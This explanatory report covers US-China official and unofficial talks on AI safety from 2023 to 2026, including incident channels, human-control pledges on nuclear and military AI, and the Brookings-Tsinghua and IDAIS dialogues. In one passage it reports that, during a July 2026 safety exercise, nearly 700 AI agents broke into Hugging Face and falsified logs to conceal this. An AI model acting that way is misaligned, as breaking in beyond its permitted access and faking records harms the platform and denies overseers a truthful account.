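# US-China talks on AI safety and the limits of joint AI research

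## What dialogue, coordination and joint research mean

The United States and China build the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their presidents first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and the two governments have since talked about its dangers, with a two-year break. Scientists, scholars and former officials from both countries have also held their own meetings. In September 2026 the governments set up a new dialogue and agreed to open a line on which each can warn the other of serious AI incidents. They have not set up joint AI research or built an AI system together.

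Officials and reporters use "cooperation" for very different points along this range. After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Yet the experts interviewed that autumn for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to discuss only a way of notifying each other of incidents, not technological cooperation. Both accounts can be right because "cooperation" refers to a different activity in each. Much of the argument over how far the two countries should go depends on distinguishing such activities.

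Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House therefore announced an "SI Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name. In American documents, SI therefore means AI in general, whereas researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean machines that outthink people.

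### Official and unofficial dialogue

To illustrate all the terms, suppose a new AI model can find weak points in a hospital's computer network and help an attacker break in. Specialists expect the incident line to handle similar cases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave VOA the example of an AI-driven cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital.

Dialogue is the most limited form of cooperation between the two governments. In official dialogue, which diplomats call Track 1, serving officials speak for their governments. An American official might describe what testers saw an AI model do and ask whether Chinese hospitals have been hacked. A call on the incident line is also official dialogue. If a runaway American program disabled a hospital in Wuhan, a US official could call Beijing to say that nobody had ordered it.

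Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scientists, scholars, company staff and former officials, who cannot bind their governments. When serving officials also take part but speak only for themselves, diplomats call it Track 1.5. Specialists at USIP, the United States Institute of Peace, value Track 1.5 because officials can go beyond their talking points and try out ideas before they become policy, and Track 2 because outside experts often speak more freely with no official in the room. Such meetings can also continue when official talks break down. From 2004 to 2019, for example, think-tank experts, retired officials and serving military officers from the United States and China met to discuss nuclear strategy, in a series that NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites as a model of Track 1.5. A Track 2 meeting on the hospital problem might let an American and a Chinese security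 researcher compare how the model goes about an attack and draft a warning for their ministries, though the ministries could ignore it.

### Coordination, collaboration and codevelopment

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) makes the most useful distinction between kinds of engagement that go beyond talk. It uses *coordination* for cases where parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently and in parallel, and *collaboration* for cases where they pursue a shared goal jointly. *Cooperation* covers both.

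Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good ends, without undertaking any joint work. In the hospital case, coordination would mean that both governments adopt the same test. Each might tell its companies to test every new model on a mock hospital network before release and see how far it gets. Each country's testers would test only its own models, and the two sides would need to share only the description of the test and perhaps a pass mark. Neither side would know whether the other had really run the test. The two presidents' agreement of November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, is coordination in this sense, since each government keeps or breaks the promise at home.

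As an example of collaboration, Bucknall and colleagues cite the joint tests that the American and British AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, ran on new models in 2024. In the hospital example, American and Chinese engineers would run the break-in test together on the same model. One side would have to give the other's engineers access to a model or to testing equipment, and those engineers would learn how their counterparts get the best performance out of the model. This is one reason Bucknall and colleagues consider joint evaluation harder for rivals than agreeing on shared protocols.

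*Codevelopment* goes further than this, as it is collaboration that produces a working technology, such as an AI model or a drug, with shared costs, know-how or rights. Bucknall and colleagues have no separate word for it, but two of their historical cases fit: the International Space Station, which the United States and Russia run with other partners, and ITER, a fusion reactor project that includes rival powers and is nine years behind schedule. In the hospital case, the two governments would build a defence together, such as a program that finds and fixes security holes in hospital software. They would have to pool code, tell each other about their own hospitals' weaknesses and agree on who owns the result.

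They would also have built something that finds security holes, which is what an attacker wants. There is some evidence for this worry. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

Scholars do not agree on what these words mean, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge, and real arrangements can move from one category to another. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange, which is all Bessent described, is dialogue. If both governments then adopted the same practice, it would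 become coordination, and if their engineers tested a model together, it would be collaboration.

Dialogue, coordination and joint research do not have to happen in that order. American and Chinese academics write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and they did so long before their governments held any dialogue on AI.

### Safety research and the shared dangers

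An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI safety research is technical work on making such systems less likely to do harm. Researchers test what a model can do before its public release, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and build monitors to detect misbehavior. Bucknall and colleagues also include work on verification, meaning ways for one party to check another's claims about its AI systems or computers. An example is a method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model.

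Three dangers recur in the talks. The first is that criminals or terrorists may use a model for attacks they could not manage alone, especially in hacking and biology. In May 2026 Bessent said the coming talks were meant to make sure that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", in an interview transcribed in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also sees misuse as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

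People may also lose control of a system that nobody meant to use as a weapon. This concern is mostly about agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Xiao adds that an open Chinese model from the company Z.ai helped contain them.

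The remaining danger is accidental escalation between armed forces. Commanders on one side may mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate, and Xiao warns that they might have little time to tell the difference. The 2024 nuclear agreement is relevant here, as is the understanding Bessent reported from Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Bessent's account from his CNBC interview.

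The two governments have not published an agreed list of dangers. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent said in September that he wanted to start discussing protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers, and he suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state actors. Chinese scholars tend to include a wider range of issues. In remarks collected by the newsletter aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, included AI's effects on employment among the subjects for cooperation. Xiao would add the protection of children.

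### Where the two countries stand in December 2026

American companies have a small lead. Their best models are closed, meaning customers use them through the company's service and never hold a copy. The best-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights (the numbers a model has learned in training) and others can download and run the model. Analysts therefore usually compare the best Chinese open-weight model with the best closed American one and ask how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

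By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap has been shrinking. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the joint tests under an earlier name, estimated it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated it at about 4.4 months.

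The three-month figure probably understates the gap somewhat. All these figures rest on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, and developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months when the test contents were public and eight to ten months when they were private. When the earlier Kimi K3 came out in July, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the gap was six months and suspected that the model did better on benchmarks than in practical work. The comparison also leaves out anything that companies on either side have not released. The US lead seems to be three months on published tests and probably more in practical use.

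Open weights also matter for the danger of misuse, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have already copied. However, the open-weight model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Those requirements put it out of reach of most hobbyists, but not of a well-funded group.

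### The offices and companies that matter

The US Treasury, under Bessent, now leads the talks for Washington. His Chinese counterpart is Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is in charge of economic policy. At the first official dialogue, in May 2024, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led for China. China's science ministry, industry ministry, state planning commission and internet regulator also took part. Since May 2026 the two trade negotiating teams have done most of the coordinating, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which predicts that the talks will lean towards trade questions as a result. The US Commerce Department does not lead the dialogue but strongly influences it because it runs export controls, which require a government licence before certain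 goods, software or knowledge may pass to foreigners.

Companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models. Bessent names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three American leaders. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities understand frontier models best, but only governments can make policy or manage a crisis. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for an incident line to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it cannot pass on warnings it has not received.

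Relations between US and Chinese AI companies are poor. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

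The talks and the rivalry continued side by side in November 2026. Six days after Bessent's speech about exchanging best practices, the Commerce Department announced new licence rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. The rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rules, sat beside Trump at the meeting.

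The United States and Britain tested new AI models together, but the United States and China have only held talks and made a few parallel promises, even though their officials name many of the same dangers and their scientists already publish together.

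## Government talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco. As far as is publicly known, their officials have since held one meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and discussed it again during trade talks in New York in September 2026. The presidents have made a few further promises at their own summits. Most of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries that each government writes and publishes after a meeting. A point that appears in both readouts is probably common ground, but a point in only one may be only what that side wanted.

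### Woodside and Geneva

At Woodside the presidents agreed on little about AI beyond the need for a meeting. According to the American account, government experts from both countries should meet to address the risks of advanced AI systems. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) describes the same agreement as the launch of an "intergovernmental AI dialogue mechanism", which sounds more like a regular series of meetings.

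Some specialists had hoped the summit would produce a promise to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council (NSC) official, told Breaking Defense beforehand that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit", and he and other experts thought nuclear command was an ideal subject for one. Neither Biden's remarks nor the White House readout included such a promise.

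The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American side, which included officials from the Commerce Department. Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, which included officials from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and from the economic and technology agencies.

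Accounts differ on how senior the officials were. Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, called the American envoys high-level. Manoj Harjani, a research fellow in Singapore, called the officials on both sides mid-level in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024). His description fits better, since the heads of both teams ranked well below minister. The officials were not expected to negotiate anything. The White House had announced beforehand that the two sides would exchange views on the risks of advanced AI and on how each government sought to address them.

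Both governments called the talks constructive, but their readouts otherwise have little in common. According to the American readout, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), the Americans spoke about AI's benefits for rich and poor countries alike and the need for safe and trustworthy systems. They also raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but Watson did not say what misuse they meant.

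The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs translated, does not mention misuse. The Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance and hoped for a framework and standards that most countries could accept. They also protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. Harjani takes this to mean export controls, and cites a Reuters report from around that time that Washington might extend its controls from chips to the software of advanced models.

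Each delegation brought a grievance that the other had no intention of settling in Geneva. Geopolitechs concluded that the meeting produced very limited consensus and no agreement, but Harjani thought that holding it at all set a useful precedent after months of tense relations.

The Chinese government called the event the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implies a second, while the US government called it talks on AI risk and safety. Watson affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open, but neither readout included a date for another meeting.

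### The nuclear statement of November 2024

American officials kept pressing China to promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, after the Woodside summit ended without such a promise. In May 2024 a State Department official urged China to match the commitment the United States had made in 2022. The request was somewhat urgent because China's arsenal was growing. Harjani cites an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads in January 2024, up from 410 a year earlier, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile.

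Nearly 100 countries took part in a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. The summit adopted a non-binding text on the need to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not sign it (Fortune, 2024).

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and did agree on a version of the promise. According to the White House statement published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary also included the nuclear point. This was the two countries' first such declaration, according to the Bangkok Post's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

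The Lima wording is narrower than the Seoul wording, which may help explain why Xi accepted it. A government could use AI to spot incoming missiles or suggest targets and still honour the Lima sentence, as long as a person made the final decision. The Seoul text refers to "all actions", which leaves less room for such uses. Xi may also have found a statement with one other country easier to accept than a conference text, though neither government has been quoted giving either reason.

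Biden and Xi's 2024 promise not to give AI control over nuclear weapons probably required little of either side. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was not prompted by fear that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He called human control over their use "a good place to start" in The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). No treaty followed, and the promise consists of matching lines in the two governments' separate summaries. It is still the most specific commitment on AI that both governments have put in writing.

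### Why the talks lapsed

A second round of the Geneva talks never took place under Biden, and the reason is not well documented. The Fudan scholars write that both sides had scheduled one, but that it did not start as planned after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. They don't say why. Harjani had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks altogether. His forecast is consistent with what happened but doesn't establish the cause.

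Trump's return also cannot explain the delay in the eight months between Geneva and the end of Biden's term. The lack of a fixed date probably made delay easier, and the quarrel over export controls gave Chinese officials little reason to hurry. The American election may also have made both sides wait. These explanations are guesses based on the circumstances.

The US and Chinese presidents returned to the subject of AI on 30 October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, for the first time in Trump's second term. The Fudan scholars report that AI was on a list of areas with good prospects for cooperation. The meeting's more important result at the time was a pause in the trade war, which gave the two trade teams a reason to keep meeting. The two governments held no official AI talks for almost another year.

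### How Mythos revived interest

By the spring of 2026, the American company Anthropic had given a limited group of users access to Mythos, an AI model that was highly capable of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of short comments by specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues that the release partly drove the interest in AI safety in the days before Trump's visit to Beijing that May. In her view, official talk about AI risk had been abstract and "feel-good" until Mythos shifted its focus to cyberattacks on particular systems.

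Chinese officials did not take the model seriously at first, according to Lee. They suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying Chinese users access. They later came to worry instead that if American firms could build such tools and keep them from China, Chinese telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics would be exposed to attacks that Chinese engineers had no equivalent tool to prepare for. An agreement on misuse and crisis communication would offer China some protection, and Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to support one.

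On the American side, Bessent worried that such abilities would spread to non-state actors, while Chinese officials feared that they would stay in American hands. Both fears are reasons to talk, but they lead to different agreements. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, thinks Washington should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models, which would directly address the Chinese concern. No official text since then contains anything like this.

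Lee and Triolo are outside analysts, and Lee says only that Mythos "appears" to have been partly responsible. Other causes are plausible. AI was already on the Busan list months earlier, and the trade truce had made it easier for senior officials to meet. The Fudan scholars, writing just before the Beijing summit, attribute the renewed interest to the general growth of AI risks and a shrinking American lead, and don't mention Mythos. Most likely, the truce made talks possible and Mythos made them seem urgent.

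### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Press reports before the summit gave a fairly clear idea of what the two sides were considering. The Fudan scholars cite The Wall Street Journal, which reported on 6 May that Washington and Beijing were weighing an official dialogue on AI under Bessent's leadership. The possible agenda had narrowed to three risks:

- the unexpected failure of a frontier model, or loss of control over it;
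- autonomous weapons that behave in ways their operators did not intend;
- large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open models.

Sources in the Trump administration told Reuters that the two countries needed a way to communicate to avoid an accidental conflict. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesperson said only that the two sides were in touch about the visit.

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards the Chinese government announced that the two countries would hold a government dialogue on AI. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It lists China's initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, through which the governments would manage their commercial relations.

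The Americans do seem to have agreed to a dialogue on AI, although the fact sheet did not mention it. Bessent had spoken publicly about the coming talks, and in July Reuters reported that the presidents had agreed in May to start them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The fact sheet advertised commercial wins for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", as its full title puts it, so its omission of the talks is weak evidence against an agreement.

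According to the same July report, the first session would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda. It also reported a theory from Chinese state media and commentators that the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared China was winning. They cited AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The timing does not fit this theory well, because Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks two months before the conference.

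### New York and Washington, September 2026

The September session was part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its headline and in one sentence at the end, which says the teams also discussed it. An American account, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), adds that Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents. The session appears to have been the first official exchange on AI since Geneva, 28 months earlier.

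Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and this time both governments put commitments on AI in writing. The Chinese text, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh among eight points. The Korea Times quotes the American text. In both texts, the governments commit to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents.

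The small differences between the texts are worth noting, mostly because so little separates them:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agree to establish one for AI incidents |

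The White House also announced that the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, so the Chinese side either understood that agreement differently or has not acted on it. Both texts refer to the "next exchange", which suggests that the governments counted the New York talks as the first.

Both texts describe only dialogue and notification, with no mention of joint research, shared tests or common rules for companies. Trump made clear that he wanted these limits. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above most measured estimates, and added that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

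The commitment to a channel also lacked detail. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This promise doesn't mention AI but is relevant to it. If an AI system caused a dangerous incident at sea, for instance, military officers would need a way to explain it to each other quickly. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and neither text explains how the two would fit together.

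### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming presidential meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected an exchange on keeping human judgment in command, in addition to the one on testing models. He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

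This was the most ambitious agenda a senior American official had described since Geneva. Comparing testing methods requires people who know how to test models, but the published account of the New York talks names only He, Bessent and Greer.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its new rules on access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to those rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

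The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this to Xi, whereas it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. This suggests that the line about human control is a Chinese proposal, which Trump may or may not have accepted. The readout doesn't mention model testing or the incident channel.

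Speaking to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology but also said that people had to be careful with it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins." Both quotations are consistent with preferring deals between two powers to worldwide rules. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, gives a similar interpretation. He thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

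After the talks in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, so the public evidence for it is mainly one American participant's account.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways that differ in meaning. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later he says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a ship used AI to shoot down incoming missiles, the first version would require a person to take part in each decision to fire, which may be too slow to save the ship. The second would permit automatic fire once a person had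 approved the operation.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, and they still have to agree on which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without such limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on whatever AI recommends.

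Xi's sentence about human control makes it quite plausible that the presidents discussed the subject. It is much less certain what Xi accepted. Trump and Xi made a written military commitment that day, when they and the Russian president issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", yet they left the understanding on AI unwritten. Compared with the Lima statement, that understanding covers far more military activity, but there is much less evidence that both governments regard themselves as bound by it.

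### Whether the dialogue met in November

In the September texts, the governments promised another exchange by or in November, but it is unclear whether a separate one took place. Neither Xinhua's readout nor the published account of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the AI dialogue. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" would be the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and that now looks like the best explanation. If so, the governments kept their promise only minimally, because the presidents had many other subjects to cover.

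The incident channel was still unfinished on the day of the meeting, when Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides were due to settle its details in the following days.

The next occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where Reuters expects Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time that year. The September texts set no dates for the dialogue beyond November.

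### What changed between Biden and Trump

Bessent and He now lead the talks, which technology and foreign policy officials ran under Biden. Both are far more senior than the people who met in Geneva and can speak for their presidents with more authority, but they are much less specialised. Bessent is also responsible for tariffs and will chair the Board of Investment, so AI is one of many issues he handles.

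The agenda has also become more practical. In Geneva the two sides explained their general approaches, and China pressed for a larger United Nations role. The 2026 talks have covered specific dangers, an incident channel and possibly testing methods. This is an improvement because it is easier to tell whether a channel exists than whether an exchange of views has achieved anything.

The link to trade is harder to judge. The Fudan scholars defend it because the trade teams meet often and their channel has proved fairly stable. The Geneva talks had no such support and stopped after one meeting. But AI talks that depend on trade negotiators may also stop when trade relations worsen, and in September the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months. Harjani warned in 2024 that no one can fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship, and that warning applies even more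 strongly to this arrangement.

The published commitments so far do not support the Fudan scholars' prediction that the talks would lean towards trade. The September texts cover AI and trade under separate headings, and neither mentions chips in its passage on AI. The Commerce Department's November rules suggest that Washington does not treat restraint on chips as a condition of the dialogue.

The main commitments, and what had come of them by early December 2026, are these:

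| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Form | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government experts should meet on AI risks | Accounts from both governments | One meeting, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House statement, echoed in the Chinese summary | No known joint follow-up |
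| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Chinese announcement; absent from the US fact sheet | Discussion during the New York trade talks in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | An SI or AI Dialogue, with another exchange by or in November | Written texts from both governments | The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen; no sign of a separate session |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Written texts from both governments | Details still open on 19 November |
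| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI | Bessent's spoken account only | No public explanation of how it would work |

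## Talks between scientists and former officials

Official talks on AI lapsed between May 2024 and September 2026, but scientists, scholars and former officials from both countries kept meeting. Their longest-running series began in 2019, four years before the two presidents first discussed AI. Participants in such meetings have since produced a glossary of military AI terms, four joint statements and a shared list of research priorities. Some say they prepared the way for the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons.

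### How an unofficial dialogue works

Think tanks or universities usually convene the meetings, and private donors often pay for them. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University run the series that began in 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, have funded it. The two teams meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

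Participants generally promise not to attribute remarks, and many meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule in its summary of a discussion of that summer's AI summits. Without naming anyone, it reports that "several" participants were hopeful and "others" cautious.

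Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, joined several unofficial talks on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. But outsiders can rarely check who proposed an idea or whose mind changed.

Ideas from these meetings have no official standing until a government takes them up. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, described one case to KPBS. Direct talks between the two militaries had broken off in 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. American officials used unofficial meetings to suggest how senior the participants in new talks might be and what they might discuss. They then negotiated over these ideas through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed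 at Woodside to resume the military talks.

Ideas can also come from outside government. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says people in government don't have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every issue. He says outside experts do, and that governments keep "total deniability" if they dislike the result.

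Scott Kennedy, who takes part in similar talks at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told KPBS that such talks can gain time and do preparatory work but cannot make up for a lack of political leadership. Some participants said the Trump administration engages less with unofficial talks than its predecessors did.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings proposed the dialogue after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and the two teams first met that October. Chris Meserole, one of the founders, recalls in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that they feared an arms race driven by misunderstanding. If each side believes the other is ignoring the ways AI can fail, each has a reason to cut corners on safety to keep up. The teams therefore exchanged memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole thinks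 showed that both sides understood the dangers.

The participants also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, wrote scenarios in which an accident happened and the players weren't told which country had caused it. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Each team also proposed its own scenarios, and the differences between them showed what each team feared most.

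In February 2024 the teams met to discuss the glossary's first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared definitions the two governments had already published and did not try to negotiate common ones. The glossary came out that August. Official promises can depend on such definitions. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding, for instance, leaves open what counts as a "major military operation".

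Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, has found the Chinese participants more sceptical than the Americans that AI will soon equal human abilities across the board. Dong Ting of Tsinghua attributes this partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical uses.

By June 2026 the two institutions had held 14 rounds of dialogue and published three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Looking back over seven years, Edelman says the dialogue has rested on mutual interest rather than trust. He reports that both sides worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for hacking or biological weapons. Chinese participants now also tell him that AI is moving faster than their government can manage, a complaint he had long heard from Americans.

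Hass told Edelman that some rounds of the unofficial talks seemed to achieve nothing, and Xiao Qian acknowledged in 2025 that new sanctions made the meetings harder. Hass called the official Geneva meeting of 2024 "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met in Munich three months earlier, but their talks did not ensure that the official meeting was well prepared.

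### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) issue a public statement after every meeting, whereas the Brookings-Tsinghua teams published nothing for their first few years. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio convened the first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The organiser is now the Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the research group FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

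The four statements made these main requests:

| Meeting | Requests to developers | Requests to governments |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Spend about 30% of research budgets on safety | Register and audit advanced systems; create an international regulator |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Show that models will not cross five "red lines"; spend at least a third of research budgets on safety | Register the most powerful models; let only countries that meet global standards sell to global markets |
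| Venice, September 2024 | Make a detailed case that a highly capable model is safe before releasing it | Prepare for emergencies together; set up incident reporting; fund research on verification |
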